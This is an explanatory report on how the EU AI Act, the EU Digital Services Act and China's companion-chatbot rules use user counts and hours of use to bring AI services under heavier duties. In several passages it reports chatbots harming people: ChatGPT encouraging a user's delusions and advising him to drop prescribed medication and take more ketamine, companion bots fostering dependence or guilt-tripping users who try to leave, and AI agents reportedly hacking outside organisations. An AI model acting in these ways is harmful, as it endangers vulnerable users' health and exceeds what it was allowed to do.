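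They are concerned that an assistant's small bias could do harm because it reaches millions of users. Besides politics and gender, they give the examples of culture and climate change. A model that defaults to American cultural norms could gradually make societies more alike and serve less-represented groups worse. One that gives misleading answers about climate change could leave many people with the same misconception. Companies need different methods to find such faults than to detect dangerous abilities.

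Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, by giving it an input that it responds to. They include someone who types a question into a chatbot, uploads a document for analysis or sends requests from a program. They exclude someone who reads an article that a model wrote or whose email passes through an AI spam filter.

Their basic measure is:

Reach = number of users who send more than N requests to a given model within a period T

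They suggest a month for T. N should be higher than 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. If an app doesn't require registration, the company would count internet (IP) addresses. When other companies' software uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send it requests, the company would count its customers. Counting requests or access keys would be misleading, because one customer can send millions of requests and hold many keys, and can use those keys for several models.

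The choice of N can matter as much as the threshold. For example, 12 million people in the EU might use an assistant in a given month, with 5 million sending one request, 4 million sending between 2 and 10, and 3 million sending more than 10. If only people who send more than N requests count as users, the assistant has 7 million users when N is 1 and 3 million when N is 10. A threshold of 5 million would cover it in the first case but not in the second. In both cases, a person who sends 11 requests counts the same as one who sends 1,000, so the measure doesn't identify who relies on the assistant most.

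Every month, each company that offers a model, whether its own or someone else's, would send the authority a file with one row per model and separate columns for registered users, IP addresses and API customers. The authority would then add up each model's users across all the companies.

The plan has two main thresholds. The reporting threshold determines which companies must send figures. It is based on how many people use any of a company's general-purpose models, because a company with few staff and little revenue can still have many users. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. The trigger threshold, which determines when a model's reach counts towards systemic risk, would be much higher, probably in the millions.

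They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting exact figures for either threshold, because there is very little public information on how many people in the EU use each model. The authority could then set the reporting threshold so that the reports cover, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest companies. Once a company has to report, it would continue until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold.

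The plan may need a new legal basis because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to a "provider". The European Commission describes a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that hosts another firm's open model would not normally qualify, nor would the maker of a travel app that uses it. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for anyone who makes a model available to users, and they do not address whether the Act permits such reporting duties.

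### One model, three companies

Suppose three companies offer the same model in the EU. The developer has its own chat app and an API. A cloud company sells access to the model through a second API, and one of its customers is a travel app with a chat assistant. For one month they report these invented figures:

| | Registered users | IP addresses | API customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3,000,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 3,420,000 |
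| Cloud company | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Travel app | 1,500,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,500,000 |
| All three | 4,500,000 | 400,000 | 25,000 | 4,925,000 |

If only the developer and the cloud company reported, the total would be 3,425,000. The travel app's 1.5 million users would appear as a single API customer. Röttger and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also want figures from companies that build their own apps on a model.

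The total counts some people more than once. If 600,000 people use both the chat app and the travel app, they count twice. If the 400,000 IP addresses belong to only 250,000 people, who switch between home and mobile connections, the total includes another 150,000 duplicates. The travel app also counts as one API customer. Ignoring smaller overlaps, the true number is about 4,175,000, so the reported total is 18% too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect but give no figures to support this.

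The total could also be too low. If 2,000 of the other API customers run small apps with 1,000 users each, and the reporting threshold is 5,000 users, none of these apps has to report and the total leaves out 2 million people. If none of those people use the model elsewhere, the model has about 6.2 million users, and a trigger threshold of 5 million would wrongly miss it. Lowering the reporting threshold to 500 would fix this, but 2,000 more companies would have to send monthly files.

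The problem is less serious if the market is concentrated. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies to serve most users, in which case the small apps add little. The errors also matter only for models near the threshold. If a model is counted as having 60 million users, an overcount of 2 million doesn't change whether it meets the threshold.

### Downloads, surveys and indirect exposure

Röttger and colleagues reject public statistics as a way to count users, though relying on them would spare companies the work of reporting. They considered downloads, bookmarks on programming sites, search volume, social media mentions, academic citations and news coverage. These figures indicate a model's popularity, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month or when that number falls below a threshold. A company might download an open model once and offer it to 10 million people, and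 10,000 hobbyists might download it and never run it. There are no download figures for closed models, and companies could easily inflate their social media mentions.

They also reject surveys, because most ChatGPT users don't know which model is answering them, let alone which version. Officials would also need to survey a large sample in every member state about once a month, which would be expensive. Rejecting surveys seems right for a rule that counts users by model, but they could still help check companies' figures. If a company reported 3 million users and a survey suggested that 15 million people used its app, officials would have good reason to investigate.

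Leaving out indirect exposure is harder to justify on grounds of harm. Röttger and colleagues argue that counting it would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model and make the measure useless. That is a fair practical point, but their own examples include gender stereotypes in creative writing. If 5,000 copywriters use a model that produces such stereotypes, millions of people may read the results without ever sending it a request. With only 5,000 users, the model would stay well below any likely trigger threshold.

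Their measure also leaves out use in critical settings and the effects of AI as a whole. The Act's presumption for business users would do little to cover the service that sorts emergency patients, because a hospital and a florist each count as one user.

### When a new version replaces the old one

The Act regulates models, so Röttger and colleagues count the users of each model separately. Their example of a model is a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024, as distinct from the ChatGPT service. If every dated version counted as a separate model, companies could avoid designation through routine updates. For example, an assistant might have 30 million users in the EU and run on a version that its developer replaces every three months. If the Commission needs six months to gather reports and decide, each version will have been replaced before the Commission can designate it.

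Apps that use several models cause a similar problem. With N set at 5, a person who sends 12 requests a month, four to each of three models, does not count as a user of any of them.

The European Commission's definition of a model solves part of this problem. The Commission treats all versions that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the company renames them. It chose this rule because nobody has yet found a good boundary between minor updates and new models. But if a developer carries out a new pre-training run once a year, the Commission could designate the model after six months, and the duties would apply only for the remaining six, covering about half of the model's use. The user count for the next model would then start from zero, although the same 30 million people were using the same app.

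The rule has two further drawbacks for counting users. First, the Commission admits that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the developer has not published. The operator of a travel app would need those details to report its users under the right model. Second, versions from one pre-training run can behave differently, because later training may add a political slant or remove one. A total of 30 million users might combine 20 million who received slanted answers with 10 million who did not. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model is new, which would suit this kind of harm better.

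Counting users by model therefore works badly for a service that often changes its model, though it can work for a model that stays in use for years. Training compute doesn't have this problem, because a new model can cross the compute threshold before its release. Since users mostly choose a service and stay with it when the model changes, a law could count the service's users instead, as the EU's platform law does with its threshold of 45 million monthly users. It could also automatically transfer a model's designation to its replacement.

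### Whether the duties would reduce the harm

Designation would help only if the duties that follow suit the harm. The main duties in the European Commission's summary fit the pathogen much better than the slanted assistant:

| Duty | Model that can help with a pathogen | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including with adversarial prompts | Can reveal the dangerous ability | Useful if the tests include ordinary questions |
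| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Clearly applies | Useful, but open to dispute under Article 3(65) |
| Report serious incidents | Useful after an attack | Usually nothing to report |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | Keeps it from attackers | Little effect on the slant |

The Act limits serious incidents to events such as a death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A slightly one-sided answer would rarely qualify, even if an assistant gave it to millions of people.

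How providers carry out these duties depends largely on the Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Röttger and colleagues examined its third draft, which singled out four risks. The drafters deliberately limited these to risks from frontier capabilities. Risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination appeared only in a secondary list that providers could consider. The draft mentioned discriminatory bias and the number of users only as possible sources of systemic risk.

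Röttger and colleagues nevertheless consider the draft compatible with a reach criterion, because most of its duties are general. For example, providers must write a report on each model's risks and could include tests for bias in it. But permitting such tests is much weaker than requiring them. A provider designated for its reach might follow the draft's priorities, spend most of its effort on weapons and hacking, and do nothing about the slant.

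The European Commission's more recent account of the duties, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), is somewhat broader. It mentions harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a company deliberately trained its assistant to sway voters, that might well count as manipulation. It is less clear that the term would cover an unintended slant that affects each user only slightly.

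Open models raise a separate problem, because a developer may publish a model that other companies then offer to millions of people. If the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, the heavier duties fall on the developer, who may not know how many users there are and cannot correct the copies that other companies run. The developer also loses the Act's exemption for open models from some documentation duties. The companies that offer the model to users would have none of these duties for it.

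### No designation for reach so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model for its reach. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so a designation should become public.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The first enforcement test concerns capabilities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

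Limited staff may also delay any use of the reach criterion. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Röttger and colleagues warn that supervising reach as well as capabilities would require expertise in both and could strain a regulator's resources. They add that it might draw attention away from frontier risks, and that some governments see bias as a political question rather than a technical safety one. This view of bias could make the Commission reluctant to begin with political slant, although slant is one of the clearest examples of harm through reach.

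Lawmakers did not change these provisions when they amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII. The preamble, set out in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not discuss how to classify models with systemic risk.

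The Act lets the Commission update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. The Commission could use such an act to set a figure for end-users, specify a monthly count or require actual use before a business counts towards the 10,000.

The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the same way, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes that threshold as under review. An increase would make the user criteria more important. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered automatically, however popular it was. The Commission would have to designate the model for the heavier duties to keep applying, unless tests showed that its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

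## The Digital Services Act and the designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission has not yet designated an AI model for its reach, but on 31 August 2026 it placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), based on its number of users. The DSA sets basic duties for all online intermediaries, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and heavier duties for the largest. The Commission designates a service as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

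According to two law firms, Pinsent Masons, in *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, and Slaughter and May, the company behind a designated service must:

- assess the service's systemic risks every year, and again before launching a feature that could critically affect them
- take proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks
- undergo an independent audit every year
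- give approved outside researchers data for studying the risks
- set up a compliance department separate from the rest of the business.

It must also publish an archive of its advertisements and pay a yearly fee for its supervision. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Because the DSA applies to services and not to models, ChatGPT stays designated when OpenAI replaces the model behind it.

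### From 11 million users to designation

OpenAI publishes EU user numbers for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web, and not for ChatGPT as a whole.

| Period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| To 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
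| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures appeared in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the newest is on OpenAI's compliance page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. On 22 October 2025, OpenAI published the first figure above the threshold, 120.4 million. The Commission said it was assessing the information, and Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still undecided in late April, when OpenAI published a figure of 159.1 million. Four months later, the Commission designated ChatGPT together with the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox.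 ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot subject to the heavier rules.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, last updated on 6 November, shows no further action on ChatGPT and lists the text of the decision as not yet available.

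The heavier duties will therefore start about fourteen months after OpenAI first published a user figure above the threshold. If use stays level in the last quarter of 2026, EU use of ChatGPT search between October 2025 and the end of December 2026 will total about 2.6 billion user-months. The Commission spent ten months deciding whether ChatGPT was the kind of service the threshold covers. Counting users did not cause the delay, since the first figure was already well over twice the threshold. Now that the Commission has answered the question of coverage, it may deal with the next chatbot faster.

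Averaging adds a smaller delay. Suppose a new assistant gains 10 million EU users every month. It has 50 million in its fifth month, but its six-month average reaches 45 million only in its seventh. Companies have to publish the average only twice a year, so the public might not learn that it has reached that level for several more months. But averaging also prevents a brief surge of curiosity about a new product from triggering duties that take months to prepare for.

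Enforcement is even slower. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. At that pace, a first fine for OpenAI would come in August 2028.

### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". A conventional search engine returns a list of links, whereas ChatGPT reads some of the pages and writes an answer.

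Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argues that a chatbot counts as a search engine because the words "in any format" do not require links. A chatbot goes through the relevant websites for the user and reports what it finds, as a search engine does. The article also notes that the Commission put substance above form when it fined the social network X in December 2025, although that case concerned who counted as the provider.

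The same article also argues, less convincingly, that the damage chatbots do to news publishers is evidence for classifying them as search engines, because the DSA is a law about risk. But designation depends on the type of service and the number of users, regardless of how much harm the service does, and the company assesses the risks only after it has been designated.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, base their case for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine on its web access. They first argued for this in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web search. OpenAI has since built search into the product, and users can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. According to the paper, both the Commission and OpenAI had applied the DSA's basic duties for search engines to ChatGPT since 2024, so the Commission only had to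 move it up a tier.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, make the broadest argument that ChatGPT is a search engine. They consider it clearly one when it has web access, and cite a recital of the AI Act stating that a chatbot can provide a search engine if it searches the web and works the results into its answer. They extend the argument to answers ChatGPT gives without searching, because the model is trained on much of the internet and can answer the same questions from what it has learned. They compare this stored knowledge to a search engine's index.

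This last step is hard to accept, because a model that answers from memory does not search any websites. The DSA's definition of an active search-engine user also refers to "indexed" information, as Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge. On their reading, almost any large language model with a chat window would be a search engine, even one without web access.

A more basic objection is that ChatGPT may not be an intermediary. The DSA covers three types of intermediary service: those that transmit other people's information, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and those that host it. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought ChatGPT fitted none of them. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts, because it stores them so that people can return to a conversation. They concede that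 its answers don't qualify as hosted content, since the model writes them. The legal basis for designation is therefore weakest for the answers, which are the most influential part of the service, and OpenAI could raise this point if it challenged the designation in court.

The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is partly one, because paying users can build customised versions of ChatGPT and publish them for others. One reason to avoid that label, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, is that it could have protected OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's answers. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its answers are someone else's content.

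### Which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can respond to prompts. It is unclear how far the duties extend to the rest of the service. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, writes that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. An assistant with a slight political slant would do most of its harm in the second kind of conversation.

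The distinction is also awkward in practice, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. Two people could ask the same question and get equally slanted answers, one based on a search and the other on the model's training. On the narrow reading, the DSA would cover only the answer based on a search.

Earlier designations give the narrow reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging. The Commission also designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people a month in the EU used Channels, the app's feature for public broadcasts.

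But companies must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one. Even if it doesn't count, they argue, a proper assessment of search would have to cover how OpenAI designed and trained the model. This seems right for slant. If the same model writes both search and chat answers, OpenAI could hardly test the search answers for slant without learning something about the chat answers. It might still correct only the search answers.

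### Companies count their own users

The companies supplied the user numbers behind the three designations of August 2026. The DSA also lets the Commission request more information or rely on any other information it has, which it has done for a few pornography sites. Companies have reasons to keep their counts low, since a count under 45 million avoids the heavier duties and the yearly supervision fee for designated services depends on the number of users.

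The clothing retailer Zalando challenged its designation in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando wanted to count about 30 million, an estimate based on the outside sellers' share of its sales. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando lost because its product pages often looked the same whoever the seller was, and it could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information. The Commission was therefore entitled to assume that all of them had.

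The Zalando ruling could affect how chatbot users are counted. Suppose an assistant has 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 30 million receive at least one answer based on a web search. If the company can identify those 30 million, the assistant stays below the threshold. If it cannot, the Commission could follow the ruling and count all 60 million. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone in either case, because any prompt may lead ChatGPT to search. They report that 46% of prompts do so, but the article in their reference list has a title about company culture, so the figure should be treated with caution. The choice of method made no difference for ChatGPT, because its search users alone were far above the threshold.

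Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common counting method led to uneven application of the law. A week later, the same court addressed part of that problem when it annulled the 2023 supervision fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had found the companies' own counts too inconsistent to compare, so it had used estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

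In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method for calculating fees. But it held that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in an annex to each fee decision. The court left the fees provisionally in place while the Commission corrected this. It also held that the number of active users must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, so a new method for calculating fees could affect which services qualify for designation. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court did not decide whether outside estimates are a fair way to count users.

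Whether a service reaches the threshold of 45 million users can depend on how it counts them. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million users who log in and, separately, 132.5 million visits from people who don't. If it had counted only people who log in, a slightly stricter definition of "active" would have put it below the threshold. In *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, the search engine DuckDuckGo reports 22.2 million EU users, with a margin of error of 1.6 million, or about 7%. For its chatbot, Duck.ai, the margin of error is as large as the estimate of 0.6 million. Roblox's 46.6 million users put it 1.6 million above the threshold, so an error of 7% could change its legal status. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did for the site Stripchat in May 2025, after the site's user numbers fell below 45 million.

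A user threshold also doesn't account for a company's ability to pay. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. For a service just above the threshold, the higher figure would be almost €6 per EU user. Wikipedia, which depends on donations, is a designated platform with 151 million monthly users. A revenue threshold like California's could have exempted it.

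### Diffuse harms and the DSA's list of risks

The duties that follow designation suit diffuse harm better than the duties in the AI laws do. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, and the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. Under the DSA, a company must look for "actual or foreseeable" negative effects in several broad areas, and these effects can build up from millions of small ones. The table applies the DSA's list of areas to harms a chatbot might cause.

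| Possible harm | Closest risk on the DSA's list | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers about politics | Civic discourse and elections | Good, but the conversation may fall outside |
| Gender or ethnic stereotypes | Fundamental rights | Good |
| Confident but wrong medical advice | Public health | Good |
| Emotional dependence, or encouragement of delusions | Mental well-being, protection of minors | Good, but this happens mostly in conversation |
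| Fewer readers for news sites | Media pluralism, as part of fundamental rights | Good |
| Users losing skills they no longer practise | Perhaps well-being | Poor |
| Disruption when the service fails | Perhaps public security | Poor |
| Job losses | None | None |

The DSA's list fits harms from what people read or see much better than harms from relying on a service, because lawmakers had social networks and search engines in mind. Most people can wait if a social network is down for a day, but if millions of people depend on an assistant to do their jobs, an outage could do far more harm than a few biased answers. OpenAI could still plausibly leave the risk of an outage out of its assessment.

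Lorente and Gardhouse compare ChatGPT with social networks and search engines risk by risk, and conclude that its risks are similarly serious. ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to spread illegal material, but it can write such material for each user on request. A search engine offers several sources to compare, whereas ChatGPT usually gives one coherent answer, and they worry that people will lose the habit of checking. They also describe a New York Times investigation into a user whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. ChatGPT also advised him to stop taking his prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

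These examples show that the harms can happen, but not how common they are. One of the most serious, a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, concerns a chatbot from a company other than OpenAI. Better evidence would have to come from large numbers of conversations, which OpenAI holds.

The DSA's rules on data access could therefore be the most useful part of the designation. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Verfassungsblog cites a finding, passed on by a publishers' trade association, that chatbot users click through to websites 95.7% less often than users of conventional search.

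Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data. That helps with a social network, where many posts are public, but ChatGPT conversations are private. Access for approved researchers has also started slowly. Germany's regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI will write the first assessment of its own service. Slaughter and May expect this to be harder than for older platforms, because AI products change quickly and there is little guidance. An assessment from January may describe a model that OpenAI has replaced by March. OpenAI would need a new assessment before the next yearly one only if it launched a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A small shift in the model's political slant after a routine update might not qualify.

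### What a count of monthly users leaves out

A person who submits one query a month to a search engine counts as much as one who uses it all day. The measure proposed by Röttger and colleagues has much the same weakness. For emotional dependence, the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours matter most, so hours of use, which feature in China's rules for AI companions, would be a better measure. A user count can also stop rising once nearly everyone who wants a service has it, even if each person keeps spending more time on it.

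The DSA also has no further tiers above the threshold, so Roblox, with 46.6 million users, has broadly the same duties as YouTube, with 416.6 million, although the DSA requires measures in proportion to the risk. Because the threshold applies to the whole EU, it can miss a service that dominates one country. An assistant used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would have fewer than 45 million users, but it could influence a Polish election more than ChatGPT influences any election.

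A larger gap is that counting users by service does not capture the total number of people using one model through different companies' products. Businesses that build their own services on OpenAI's models through its API do not inherit ChatGPT's status, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. If ten companies each offered an assistant with 20 million EU users, all running on the same model, a fault in that model could reach up to 200 million people without any of the assistants crossing the threshold.

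Some assistants come under the DSA because of the product that contains them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, using its powers over X as a designated platform, so it did not need to know how many people used Grok. Google's AI Overviews are likewise part of a search engine with 364 million monthly users. Because the Commission has already designated the larger product, the DSA can apply to a new feature from the day it launches.

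An assistant inside word-processing software or a company's internal systems is usually not part of a designated product. To come under the heavier rules, it would have to qualify as a search engine or platform in its own right and reach 45 million users. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises any company whose assistant searches the web to expect designation if it has enough users in the EU. A companion chatbot that never searches could have 100 million users and still fall outside the heavier rules, unless the Commission accepted the broader definition that Lorente and Gardhouse propose.

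## China's rules for AI companions

China has special rules for companion chatbots, whether or not they search the web. The Interim Measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require anyone launching a companion chatbot to assess its safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures on 10 April with four other government bodies. The measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking, and that offer the public continuing emotional contact. Typical products are virtual partners, replicas of dead relatives and chatbots for emotional support.

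The rules aim to prevent emotional dependence. Providers must not pander to users so much that users become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers also may not make replacing social contact a goal of their services.

A psychologist quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) thinks children and older adults form attachments most easily, because AI is always available, endlessly patient and never disagrees. Xin Yanyan, a governance researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says dependence might build up as users who feel understood reveal more about themselves, the system responds more precisely to their weak points, and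 the conversations grow longer. Some chatbots also make users feel guilty for trying to leave.

Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which more than a fifth said they preferred AI as their sole conversation partner. This figure doesn't show that AI caused the preference, since children who already find it difficult to be with other people may be the ones who turn to chatbots.

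Since dependence mostly concerns the heaviest users, a plain count of users is an odd way to look for it.

### What a user count adds to an assessment at launch

A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds such features to an existing one
- new technology changes the service in a major way
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
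- there are safety risks that could affect national security or the public interest
- other circumstances apply that the authorities have specified.

The CAC and its provincial offices can also order an assessment. The monthly threshold is very low, at about one in 14,000 people in China, compared with one in ten people in the EU for the DSA's threshold.

Every new service needs an assessment at launch, so the main purpose of the user count is probably to trigger a second assessment once the company has usage data. If an app launches in January and reaches 100,000 monthly users in September, the company can describe its training data and its plan for users in crisis in the January report, but it won't have data on users' ages or how long they talk to the app until later, in time for the September report.

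The user threshold also covers services that were already running when the Measures took effect. A launch in 2024 could hardly trigger a duty that began in 2026, but a service launched then would still be covered if it had 100,000 users. The threshold is also easy to apply. Han Kun (2025), a law firm that analysed the draft, thought companies could easily tell whether they had launched a service or passed a user threshold, while the "major change" and national security triggers left more room for interpretation.

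The alternative threshold of registered users brings in more services, because inactive accounts count. An app with a million registered users is covered even if only 20,000 people still open it. There is no higher tier, so an app with 100,000 monthly users and one with 100 million face the same assessment, although the larger one must have staff and technical controls to suit its size. The Measures also don't specify how often a growing service must repeat the assessment. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can order a provider to redo an assessment that it didn't do properly.

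### Hours of use

The Measures also take account of how intensively people use a service. Each assessment must cover the number of users, how long they use the service and their ages. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but in the translated text it applies to everyone. Providers must also use a pop-up or similar notice to remind users who show such signs that they are talking to an AI.

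The reminder has an exposure-based trigger that applies to each user separately. A provider must remind anyone who uses the service for two hours, however many other users it has. The duty is slight, since the final text only requires a reminder to keep an eye on the time, whereas the draft, published by the news site Huanqiu, required providers to remind users to pause. California has a similar rule with a three-hour limit, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*.

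The reminder is also weakened by counting only continuous use. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a postgraduate who talked to an AI character for more than five hours a day, including on her way to a café or walking home from the laboratory. The same amount of use in forty-minute sessions would never trigger a reminder. A reminder based on total daily use would catch this pattern, but not a user who splits the time between two apps.

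For the assessments, hours are something to report and not a trigger, since no number of hours brings one into force. The choice of measure can reverse which of two services looks more worrying, as these invented figures show:

| | Companion app | Popular chat character |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 80,000 | 2 million |
| Average use per person per day | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Total use in 30 days | 7.2 million hours | 5 million hours |
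| People who use it for over two hours a day | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Meets the monthly user threshold | No | Yes |

The companion app has one twenty-fifth of the users but more total use and more heavy users. The number of heavy users is probably the best of these measures for dependence. Total hours can mislead, because a million people who talk for six minutes a day produce the same total as 50,000 who talk for two hours. A regulator could get all these figures from the same usage records, so reporting them would cost companies little extra.

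### Whether longer use does more harm

A duration trigger makes most sense if people who use a chatbot for longer suffer more harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial in which Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

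Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, show more problematic use and socialise less. This finding matters most for a duration trigger, but it is only a correlation. The researchers randomised the format and type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Long conversations may have made people lonely, or people who felt lonely during the study may have talked for longer.

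The randomised comparisons gave weaker and more mixed results. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text on both measures, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. That pattern again depends on how long people chose to talk. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not test whether using one is worse than using none. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than two hours without a break.

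*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later set of randomised trials, with 3,532 participants, that tested the chatbot's behaviour more directly by varying how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, relationship-seeking models became less appealing, but participants showed more signs of attachment to them and a greater intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Attachment was highest with moderately, rather than strongly, relationship-seeking models.

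These trials suggest that an hour with one chatbot can differ greatly from an hour with another. Hours are therefore a better measure within one type of product than across types. For example, a programmer who spends eight hours a day with a coding assistant may be content.

Even with AI companions, heavy use can affect people differently, but a limit on hours would treat them alike. Li told Sixth Tone that her AI character had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, exchanged more than 35,000 messages with an AI copy of her former boyfriend and found that it made her cling harder to the past.

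The evidence is good enough to justify some duties but not others. A regulator needs only a correlation to decide which services or users to examine more closely, because heavy use would help identify people at risk even if loneliness led to the heavy use. To justify cutting people off after a set time, it would need evidence that the time itself causes harm. A trial that gave some heavy users a daily limit and left others without one would be a better test. For adults, China's rules mostly stay within what the evidence supports, because users get a reminder and can then continue.

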